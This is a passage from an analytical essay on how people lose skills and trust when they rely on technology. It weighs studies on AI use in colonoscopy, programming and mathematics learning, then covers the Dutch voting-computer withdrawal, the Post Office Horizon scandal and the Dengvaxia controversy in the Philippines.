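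Countries with good information about the atomic bomb still needed years to build one, which is part of the evidence that information alone is not enough. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos during the war but did not test a bomb until 1952. This evidence is ambiguous, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions.

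Fogbank is clearer evidence that documents are not enough, since the same country was trying to repeat its own process from its own records. It also suggests a limit to the argument, because the engineers recovered the process without an unbroken line of experienced workers, and modern chemistry helped them understand it better than the people who first made it work. Losing the practice caused a costly delay, but the United States did not lose the material permanently.

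The impurity also wasn't tacit knowledge in the usual sense, because nobody knew about its role. Interviewing every retired worker would not have revealed it. Nor would interviews have revealed the depreciation differences at the accounting firm, at least with the accountants who didn't know that the software was allocating them. Exit interviews and better manuals preserve only what people know they are doing. A plant that had kept making small batches of Fogbank would have had a better chance of catching the problem, because the first batch made with the cleaner ingredient would probably have failed while experienced staff were still there to ask what had changed.

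## Doctors, programmers and students working with AI

Nobody tested the Finnish accountants' skills, but researchers have been quicker to test people who work with AI. They have compared experienced doctors' unaided work before and after AI was introduced, which can reveal deskilling. Most studies of programmers and students are experiments on people learning something new, and these can reveal never-skilling. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried that over-reliance on AI would make them lose skills.

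### Colonoscopies in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist finds them is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Software can now analyze the video during the examination and mark suspected growths on the screen.

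Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and after the centers introduced AI software. The centers introduced it in November and December 2021 as part of a randomized trial and used it only on some days. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

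| Colonoscopies without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Colonoscopies that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Only the fall in the detection rate was statistically significant, and its plausible size ranges from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

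If this was a loss of skill, lack of practice can't easily explain it. The doctors did 648 of these colonoscopies without AI in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first. They did another 734 with AI, or about 39 each, which is few compared with the thousands in a career. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker could form within weeks, but it might disappear as quickly, and a doctor with that habit could still recognize an adenoma. The Polish result is therefore a poor basis for estimating the rate of a loss that continues for years.

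### Was there a loss at all?

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the differences between the two groups of patients a major concern. Patients in the second group were slightly younger, and 55 percent were women, down from 62 percent. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, so the groups may have differed in ways they couldn't adjust for. They also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, and doctors who hurry this step find less.

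These gaps matter because the centers' work changed at about the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies that met the study's criteria rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and without withdrawal times nobody can check whether the doctors were rushing.

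The results with AI switched on also suggest that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Doctors using AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that randomized trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already been affected by using it. But a difference in patients is a simpler explanation and fits the figures at least as well.

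The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. Centers that started with high rates fell the most. Some of this unevenness may be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary period, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the centers.

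Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that the other outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This objection is weaker. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, the same proportion as the detection rate, though this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Detection of advanced adenomas held steady, but these tend to be larger and easier to see, and the doctors found only about 90 of them across both periods.

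The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden stretches of bowel, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. They recommended scheduled practice with the AI off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied, without offering new data, that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needs better studies to determine "whether this effect is genuine". Almost a year later, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, still rated the evidence as only a "signal", the label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to confounding.

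### After the software was removed

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study came from Norway in June 2026, and Yuichi Mori worked on both. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and together they did 5,013. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, rather than adenomas, so the count didn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

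| Found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterward were 0.93 times their odds before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The comparable Polish figure, 0.69, falls below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. However, the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor is most likely to miss.

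Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. This explanation is plausible, but the Norwegian study can't confirm it. The doctors always had the software on while they inspected the bowel during the AI phase, so how well they would have done without it is unknown. They may have lost some skill and recovered it, or never lost any. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, which suggests that they didn't rely on it much. Nobody seems to have measured a loss of skill from AI and then followed the same people to see how long they took to recover.

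The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because they were still gaining experience during the study, with an average of about 17 months between their first-phase and third-phase colonoscopies. If doctors at that stage normally improve, the lack of a clear improvement could mean that AI prevented some learning. Other research suggests that detection levels off early in training, in which case there was little improvement to prevent. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomized trials, found that AI helped such doctors while they were using it. These findings don't establish how doctors who train with AI will perform without it, which the meta-analysis identifies as the priority for future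 research.

The longest follow-up so far appears to be a three-year study at a single center in Japan, which installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to the same number done without it, matched on patient characteristics. Unaided detection didn't decline between 2021 and 2023. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of colonoscopies before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and the other doctors stayed about the same.

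This is good evidence against a large, steady decline among doctors who use AI part of the time, but weaker evidence against a small one, because improvement for other reasons over the three years could mask it. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, the study team included developers of the AI system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the same journal, notes that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter proposes that AI draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. Sicker patients may instead have ended up in the rooms without AI, since the study wasn't randomized and the matching may have missed some differences between patients. Either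 way, the finding concerns how doctors perform while using AI, not what skill they have lost when it is off. But it suggests that a steady adenoma detection rate may not be enough to show that doctors are still catching the growths that matter most.

### Programmers learning a new library

The best evidence of never-skilling among working adults comes from a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 software engineers a basic task that required learning a programming library (a package of ready-made code). All the engineers could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on what they had learned, without using AI.

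The engineers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent, according to Lenharo. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports this as a 17 percent reduction, but the gap is 17 percentage points, so the AI users scored about a quarter lower. The average AI user did worse than roughly 77 percent of the engineers who worked without it. The AI users did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, a skill programmers need to check what an AI writes. They also didn't finish the task significantly faster.

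Shen and Tamkin reviewed screen recordings to see how engineers used the assistant. Those who delegated the work to it learned the least, while those who engaged with its answers learned more. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the gap in learning may partly reflect other differences between them. For example, someone with little interest in the library may both delegate more and learn less.

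The engineers in the trial failed to learn a new library in one sitting, but they could program both before and after the experiment. The subtitle of Lenharo's article is therefore wrong to present the trial as evidence that AI degrades engineers' abilities. Some of the engineers would presumably have learned the library later if their work had required it. The result is more worrying for beginners who learn everything with AI, but the trial didn't follow any for long enough to show how they fare.

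### Students with and without a guided tutor

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students practicing mathematics. One group had a chatbot that would give them answers, another had a tutoring version that encouraged them to work through the problem, and the rest practiced as usual. Tsipursky (2026) summarizes the results in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, and I have put them in relative terms below.

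| Compared with ordinary practice | Practice scores | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both tools were a great success. But the students with the unrestricted chatbot had mostly learned to get answers from it. The guided tutor prevented the harm, and students made huge gains while using it, but it left them no better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. Because Bastani and colleagues assigned the tools at random, their study shows more firmly than the engineers' screen recordings that the kind of help makes a difference.

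### Fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether even a brief session with AI affects how well people perform and persist without it afterward. In the first experiment, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the rest worked alone. The assistant already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

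Part of that gap came from the study's design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with AI, because people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. The AI group therefore kept more of them.

Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a second experiment with 585 people after exclusions, screening them with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71 percent against 77 percent) but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not. They also asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

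| Use of AI | People | Solved afterwards | Skipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had it but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who had the assistant but ignored it did much better than people who never had it. An unused chatbot can't have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but that test consisted of three easy problems and wouldn't have separated good students from very good ones. These results therefore don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is safe.

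The people working alone likely did better because they had just practiced on a dozen similar problems, with corrections, while most of the AI group had not. The adults in these experiments can't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Effort probably mattered too, since nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right and people had little reason to keep trying once the help was gone. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. They worry that such effects could accumulate with daily use, but their experiments don't test that.

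### Studies that found no loss or a gain

Other studies have found that people using AI learned as much as those without it, or more. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those given an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others when later tested without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, by Fan and colleagues (2025), 117 people wrote better essays with ChatGPT but learned neither more nor less than the comparison group.

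The most encouraging workplace evidence comes from a study of 5,172 customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. On average they resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. According to Tsipursky, agents who had been using the tool kept some of their gains during outages, and the less experienced ones had begun to communicate more like the best performers.

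These newcomers seem to have learned the job partly from the tool, the opposite of never-skilling. Tsipursky suggests that it helped them to revise a suggested reply, see how the customer reacted and then handle the next case, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. No study has tested that explanation directly. Outages are also short, so they can't show how the agents would have performed after months without the tool.

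Longer studies of people who use chatbots are scarce and weak. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months, with between 21 and 36 respondents each time. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 percent. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say six months was too short to show how people's skills would develop or whether a change would reverse.

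### Stack Overflow

A profession can also lose the places where its members teach one another. On the website Stack Overflow, programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Activity there was already declining when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it then fell much faster.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) tried to work out how much of this was due to ChatGPT by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had dropped substantially relative to the other sites. ChatGPT was replacing more than beginners' questions, since experienced and inexperienced users cut back to a similar degree and the quality of posts, judged by other users' votes, didn't change significantly.

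This is strong evidence that programmers moved their questions elsewhere, but we can learn little from it about how much they know. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot may understand it as well as one who gets it from a stranger, or less well, as Shen and Tamkin's trial suggests. The number of questions on a website would fall in either case, and it would also fall if programmers were becoming more capable and needed less help.

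Losing the site could still erode expertise later. Experienced programmers who answered questions there practiced diagnosing unfamiliar problems, and they left answers for anyone who later ran into the same ones. Those answers are still online, but they don't cover software released since. When a programmer solves a new problem in private with a chatbot, the solution may never reach anyone else.

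## Dutch voting computers and the British Post Office's accounting system

An institution can lose the public's trust over faulty technology, but only after people find out about the fault. The Dutch government and the British Post Office both relied for years on software that outsiders could not inspect. The Dutch government gave up its voting computers within two years of campaigners first challenging them. The Post Office defended its accounting system, Horizon, for about two decades, and courts convicted hundreds of innocent people based on Horizon's figures.

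### Voting without a paper record

Two Dutch municipalities adopted voting machines in 1966, according to *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024). Electronic machines appeared in the late 1980s, and the government promoted them from 1994. *Netherlands* (2013), a history by NDI, a US organization that supports democracy abroad, reports that 95 percent of voters were using machines by the late 1990s. That figure may be a little high, since Amsterdam, the largest city, first voted by computer in March 2006.

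Voting machines mainly made work easier for the municipalities that run Dutch elections. A paper ballot can list more than 600 candidates, and officials had to unfold every sheet and find the one marked box. On the most common machine, made by the Dutch company Nedap, voters pressed a button next to a candidate's name and the vote was stored in memory. The machine kept no paper record, so a recount was impossible. Officials could check that the candidates' votes added up to the party totals, but this was not an independent check because the machine had produced both sets of figures.

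According to *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009), outsiders could check very little about the voting machines. Only the testing institute that approved them saw the source code, and its reports were secret. Freedom of information requests failed because the code belonged to the manufacturer. The 14 sections of official requirements covered problems such as power cuts and broken components, but they didn't mention recounts and mostly ignored deliberate fraud. When Ireland decided that the Nedap machines it had bought were unfit for elections, Dutch politicians and citizens asked questions, and the government replied that all was well. One of Duenas-Cid's interviewees thought that ten years of smooth elections had made everyone complacent.

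### From a television broadcast to the red pencil

When Amsterdam voted in March 2006, Rop Gonggrijp, a well-known hacker, objected to the computer in the polling station. That summer he founded a group called "We don't trust voting computers". The group bought two of the machines from a city council and studied them for about five weeks, according to NDI. Its members insisted on the word "computers" because "machine" suggests a device with one fixed function, and they reprogrammed a Nedap to play chess to show that it could do other things.

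The group presented its findings on national television on October 4, 2006, seven weeks before a general election. Someone with access to a machine could replace the chips that held its program and make it miscount votes, probably without anyone noticing. The group did not show that anyone had committed such fraud. Radio signals from the display could also reveal a voter's choice to someone listening nearby.

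Officials had reassured the public in late September, after an earlier program raised doubts. After the new broadcast, the responsible minister had the chips replaced, put seals on the machines and asked the intelligence service to examine the radio signals. The service found that machines from a second manufacturer, Sdu, leaked much more than the Nedaps, and the minister suspended them about four weeks after the broadcast. The suspension affected about 10 percent of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts received spare Nedaps and others went back to paper. The campaigners had worried most about false counts, but the radio signals forced the minister to act because election law required a secret ballot.

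In April 2007, an official commission criticized the government for having too little expertise, depending too much on outside companies and ignoring earlier warnings. On September 27, a second official commission recommended that voters choose on a screen, check a printed ballot and put it in a box, to create a paper record. The government announced the same day that it would withdraw its regulation for approving voting machines. NDI reports that four days later, an Amsterdam court canceled the approval of the Nedap voting machines in a case the campaigners had brought in March.

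Engineers then built a ballot printer shielded against radio leaks, but it weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of them one by one looked unworkable. In May 2008 the government chose paper ballots. Parliament rejected even a plan for poll workers to enter the paper votes into a machine for counting. Jacobs sat on one of the commissions and Pieters worked at the ministry during the withdrawal, so they knew the events well but were not detached observers.

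Officials have not regained trust in the machines. In June 2016, the lower house voted down a bill to experiment with ballot printers, according to a later update to cyberwar.nl's *Dutch govt to explore electronic voting again* (2015). The *Netherlands* entry in International IDEA's database of election practices, reviewed in December 2023, still lists electronic voting as abandoned.

### Did Dutch voters lose trust?

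The subtitle of *E-Voting in the Netherlands* (2008), "from General Acceptance to General Doubt in Two Years", fits officials better than voters. In a national survey tied to the November 2006 election, 84 percent of voters considered computers a trustworthy way to vote and 77 percent considered the red pencil trustworthy, according to DutchNews' *Voting computers most reliable says survey* (2007). Statistics Netherlands' official summary, *Voters prefer computer to red pencil* (2007), adds that a small majority preferred computers and 13 percent preferred the pencil. The election was seven weeks after the broadcast and three weeks after the suspension of the Sdu machines, so many of these voters had presumably heard about the problems.

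Duenas-Cid's interviews are consistent with the survey and suggest that exposing the machines' flaws did little to change the public's view of them. One interviewee recalled that people were surprised when the computers disappeared and found paper more cumbersome. But the interviews took place in 2021, mostly with people who had been directly involved, so they are weaker evidence of public opinion than a survey. Without responses to the same survey question from 2008, a later drop in trust can't be ruled out.

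Trust in elections themselves seems to have held up for at least a few years. The OSCE, an intergovernmental body that observes elections, reported a high level of confidence in the election administration in 2010. Loeber, in *Voter trust in the Netherlands*, sees signs that Dutch voters' trust in the electoral process is declining, but a general decline in political trust could explain this even if voting computers had no effect.

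Jacobs and Pieters explain the episode with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People have "confidence" in something when they rely on it without considering an alternative, as they rely on other people's cars not to break down and hit them. They "trust" it when they have compared it with an alternative and accepted the risk. Dutch voters had confidence in the machines, which they saw as an improved way of doing the same thing. The campaigners presented paper and computers as two different systems, and when officials compared the risks, they judged the computers worse. Voters never had to make that comparison, which may be why their opinion changed so little.

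### How Horizon turned errors into debts

Most British post offices are small businesses whose owners, called postmasters or subpostmasters, act as agents of the Post Office. The Post Office began installing the Horizon accounting system in branches around September 1999 and finished by early 2002. Staff entered each sale on a touchscreen, and Horizon did the accounts.

If a branch should have £20,000 in cash but an error makes Horizon show £22,000, the postmaster appears to have lost or stolen £2,000 that never existed. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained* reports that postmasters could no longer go back through the entries to find a mistake, as they had with paper accounts, and that unexplained shortfalls increased almost as soon as the system arrived. The Post Office used its unchanged contract with postmasters to demand that they make up the difference.

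The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Wyn Williams, found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, knew before the rollout that Horizon could show false gains and losses. Senior and junior Post Office employees also knew, or should have known, but the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that the figures were always accurate.

Published conviction totals differ because some cover only the Post Office's own prosecutions, which produced about 700 convictions. Cases brought by other authorities, including those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, bring the total above 900. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports about 1,000 prosecutions, of which 50 to 60 did not end in conviction, and 236 people sent to prison. The inquiry puts the share acquitted at roughly 7.5 percent. Both figures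 imply 900 to 950 convictions. Many more people repaid money they didn't owe, and by mid-2025 the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants.

### Why prosecutions did not expose the fault

For several connected reasons, hundreds of Horizon prosecutions failed to expose false evidence, even though defendants in criminal trials have a strong motive to challenge the evidence against them.

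Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became* reports that the Post Office's own security department investigated shortfalls and recommended whether to prosecute. In England and Wales, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it did not have to persuade an independent police force or prosecutor that a crime had taken place. However, independent prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also accepted Horizon's figures, which suggests that separating these roles would not have been enough.

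A change in the law also made it easier to rely on computer records in criminal cases. Until April 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on such a record in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, a body that recommends legal reforms, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary.

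Defendants could in principle overturn the presumption by producing such evidence, but they needed records of Horizon's errors, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held. A postmaster who didn't know about a particular bug could hardly ask for documents about it. The presumption would have done less damage if the prosecution had disclosed what it knew. But the inquiry heard that lawyers hid evidence and that witnesses changed their statements when the Post Office prompted them, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*.

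Keeping section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. The Post Office could have asked a Fujitsu employee to testify that the system was working, and a court with no other information might well have accepted this. The old rule would at least have made someone vouch for the system. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed accounts they knew didn't match the cash in the branch. The court had little reason to examine Horizon in those cases.

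Each postmaster also faced the accusation alone. Many later recalled Post Office staff telling them that nobody else was having such problems. A court that sees only one shortfall may think theft more likely than a rare software error. Comparing many branches could have shown that the software was the more likely cause. Suppose 20 branches in 10,000 had an unexplained shortfall in a typical year on paper, and 60 did after switching to Horizon. If nothing else had changed, Horizon would probably be behind about two-thirds of the later shortfalls, and an investigator could work this out without examining the code. The Post Office had the figures for this comparison, and because the rollout took more than two years, it could also have compared branches that had switched with those still waiting.

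### Ten years from the first press report to a judgment

The magazine Computer Weekly ended the subpostmasters' isolation in 2009 by publishing the stories of seven of them. The same year, subpostmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, led by Alan Bates. Members of Parliament took up their case, but the Post Office kept denying that Horizon produced false data and continued to prosecute subpostmasters until 2013.

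By 2016 the campaign had about 555 people ready to sue as a group. Because they sued together, the judge had to consider how Horizon worked in general instead of whether one postmaster was honest. In March 2019 the High Court ruled on the contract between the Post Office and its postmasters, and in December it ruled on Horizon itself. The judge accepted the postmasters' main arguments in both rulings. The Post Office agreed to pay £58 million, most of which went on legal fees.

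Criminal courts began hearing appeals in 2020, and the government set up the inquiry that September. By the end of 2023 the courts had quashed dozens of convictions, but hundreds remained, even though a judge had recognized the fault in the accounting system in 2019.

### A television drama and the public's trust

On January 1, 2024, the broadcaster ITV showed the first episode of *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a drama about the campaign. More than 10 million people watched it within a week. In an Opinium poll that month, 90 percent of respondents had heard of the scandal and 62 percent had heard "a lot" about it, according to London Loves Business' *Labour leads by 14 points in Opinium's first poll of 2024* (2024).

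Marketing Beat's *Post Office reputation plummets as ITV reignites awareness of Horizon scandal* (2024) reports that the government decided within days to quash the convictions together. Parliament passed the law in May. The law cleared people by category, without a court reviewing each case, and ministers accepted that it might also clear some guilty people.

Savanta and the polling company YouGov had both been running surveys about the Post Office since before the drama. The most relevant source is Savanta's *Post Office has “plummeted” from one of the most trusted brands* (2024), which compares the same trust rating a year apart. YouGov's brand score averages people's views of an organization's quality, value and so on, and runs from −100 to 100. It doesn't measure trust directly, but YouGov collects it daily, so it shows more precisely when opinion changed. YouGov's *The Post Office and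 Fujitsu among the UK's most improved brands* (2026) gives the most recent figures.

| Measure | Before the drama | After the drama |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (Savanta) | 83% (April 2023) | 69% (April 2024) |
| Over-50s who would consider using the Post Office (Savanta) | 60% (May 2023) | 40% (April 2024) |
| Brand score (YouGov) | 22.6 (January 1, 2024) | −10.8 (February 5, 2024) |
| Brand score in YouGov's yearly ranking | – | 4.5 (2025), 13.4 (2026) |

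The Post Office's trust rating in Savanta's polling fell by 10 points in January 2024, according to The Independent, so most of the yearly decline happened in one month. Savanta's headline finding, a drop from 6th to 135th place among financial brands, exaggerates the change. Many brands have similar ratings, so a fall of 14 points can move a company down more than a hundred places while over two-thirds of people still trust it. Customers may also have felt loyal to their local postmasters, who were the victims. The drop among over-50s may matter more to the Post Office, though people who say they would not consider a service may still use it.

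Some of the damage came before the drama, with the Post Office's YouGov score falling from 38.0 in September 2020 to 22.9 at the end of 2023 (Hatch, 2024, *The Post Office is struggling to recover from ITV’s dramatic Mr Bates*). But the starting point was unusually high. The score had reached 44.6 in April 2020, four months after the High Court's judgment on Horizon, so the judgment evidently made little impression on the public. *Mr Bates has taken the Post Office's brand to historic lows* (YouGov, 2024) describes the brand as largely resilient over the previous decade despite regular press coverage of the scandal.

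Trust in the Post Office fell about 24 years after Horizon arrived, 15 years after the first press report, four years after the judgment and five weeks after the drama. The facts had been public for years before most people paid attention. By 2026 the brand score had regained about 70 percent of what it lost after the drama, though this estimate compares a yearly ranking with a daily low, and the two may not be strictly comparable.

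### The inquiry and the police investigation

The public inquiry has published only the first volume of its final report, on the harm to postmasters and their compensation. The inquiry says later volumes will set out the evidence of who knew about the errors. It is now giving the people it criticizes a chance to respond, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry website. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which summarizes a BBC report, says the rest of the final report is due in early 2027.

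Police are concentrating on 15 suspects and have interviewed 12, Rowe reported in November 2026 in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. They hope to have files ready for charging decisions by late 2027 or early 2028, about 28 years after the Post Office introduced Horizon.

### Why detection took so much longer in Britain

The Dutch reacted much faster than the British once the problem was public, but the difference is smaller when counted from the introduction of each system. The Nedap machines had replaceable chips and no paper record throughout the years they were spreading.

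| | Dutch voting computers | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread introduction | From 1994 | From 1999 |
| Public exposure | October 2006 | 2009 |
| First official finding of serious problems | April 2007 | December 2019 |
| Introduction to official finding | About 13 years | About 20 years |
| Exposure to official finding | About 6 months | About 10 years |

"Detection lag" is also a slightly misleading name for what happened in Britain, because some Fujitsu employees had detected the fault before the rollout. The 20 years were mostly the time it took outsiders to prove that the fault existed.

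Access to the technology probably explains much of the contrast. A Nedap was a self-contained machine that campaigners could buy and take apart. Secrecy had protected it for more than a decade, but once campaigners had one, they needed only five weeks of work to overcome that secrecy. A postmaster had only a terminal. The records needed to explain a shortfall were on systems run by Fujitsu, which even a postmaster who was an expert programmer could not have tested.

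The two cases also differed in who could be harmed. False counts would threaten every voter and party, so the campaigners could win by showing that fraud was possible, without proving that they had personally lost anything. Horizon's errors harmed one postmaster at a time, and the accusation of theft damaged the credibility of the person who had noticed the error. Postmasters who had lost their savings or gone to prison would also have struggled to pay for a long lawsuit.

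Dutch officials had some reason to defend the voting machines, and at first they did. Municipalities liked them, and withdrawing them meant admitting to years of weak supervision. But nobody had been imprisoned because of a Nedap machine's count, and the minister could look decisive by suspending the worst machines. For the Post Office, admitting that Horizon made mistakes would have called into question past convictions and the money it had collected from postmasters. Each new prosecution made an admission more damaging, which gave the Post Office more reason to conceal the fault.

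The Dutch could go back to paper. Some districts did so with three weeks' notice in 2006, and the whole country followed once the machines had lost approval, although results came more slowly and municipalities had more work. Because voters and officials still knew how to run an election on paper, the government could act on a theoretical risk. The Post Office, by contrast, had moved every branch to Horizon by early 2002, and closing it down would have meant rebuilding the accounts of the entire network. That difficulty doesn't excuse the Post Office's denials that Horizon was at fault, since it could have kept the system and stopped treating its figures as proof of theft.

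The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon. Ministers plan to transfer the system's operation away from Fujitsu and eventually replace it, according to the UK government's *Government response* to a consultation on the Post Office's future. Williams began the inquiry assuming the current version was more robust than its predecessors, but has since warned that evidence from Fujitsu and postmasters may undermine that assumption.

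## How distrust spread from one vaccine and from one bank

The Horizon scandal mainly hurt the reputation of the Post Office itself, whereas in a cascade, distrust of one product or institution spreads to others. This happened in the Philippines after a 2017 warning about a dengue vaccine, when people lost confidence in other vaccines within months. It also happened in the United States when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, and depositors began pulling their money out of other banks within a day.

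### The risk from Dengvaxia

Dengue is a mosquito-borne virus with four types. A first infection is often mild and protects against that type, but a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe. Dengvaxia, a vaccine from the French company Sanofi, seems to act like a silent first infection. It adds protection in children who have had dengue before, but in those who haven't, the protection fades, and their first real infection may then behave like a more dangerous second one.

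The Philippine health department began giving Dengvaxia to schoolchildren in April 2016, in the regions with the most dengue. In November 2017 Sanofi warned that the vaccine could increase the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the virus, and the government suspended the program. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose.

According to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, 80 to 85 percent of the children in the program had probably already had dengue. First Draft's *Why the Dengvaxia controversy was so effective at spreading vaccine hesitancy* reports that about four in 1,000 previously uninfected people who were vaccinated developed severe dengue within five years. Together, these figures imply roughly 500 to 660 severe cases among the previously uninfected children in the program. The vaccine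 harmed fewer children than this, because some would have had severe dengue anyway. The estimate is crude because half the children received only one of the three planned doses.

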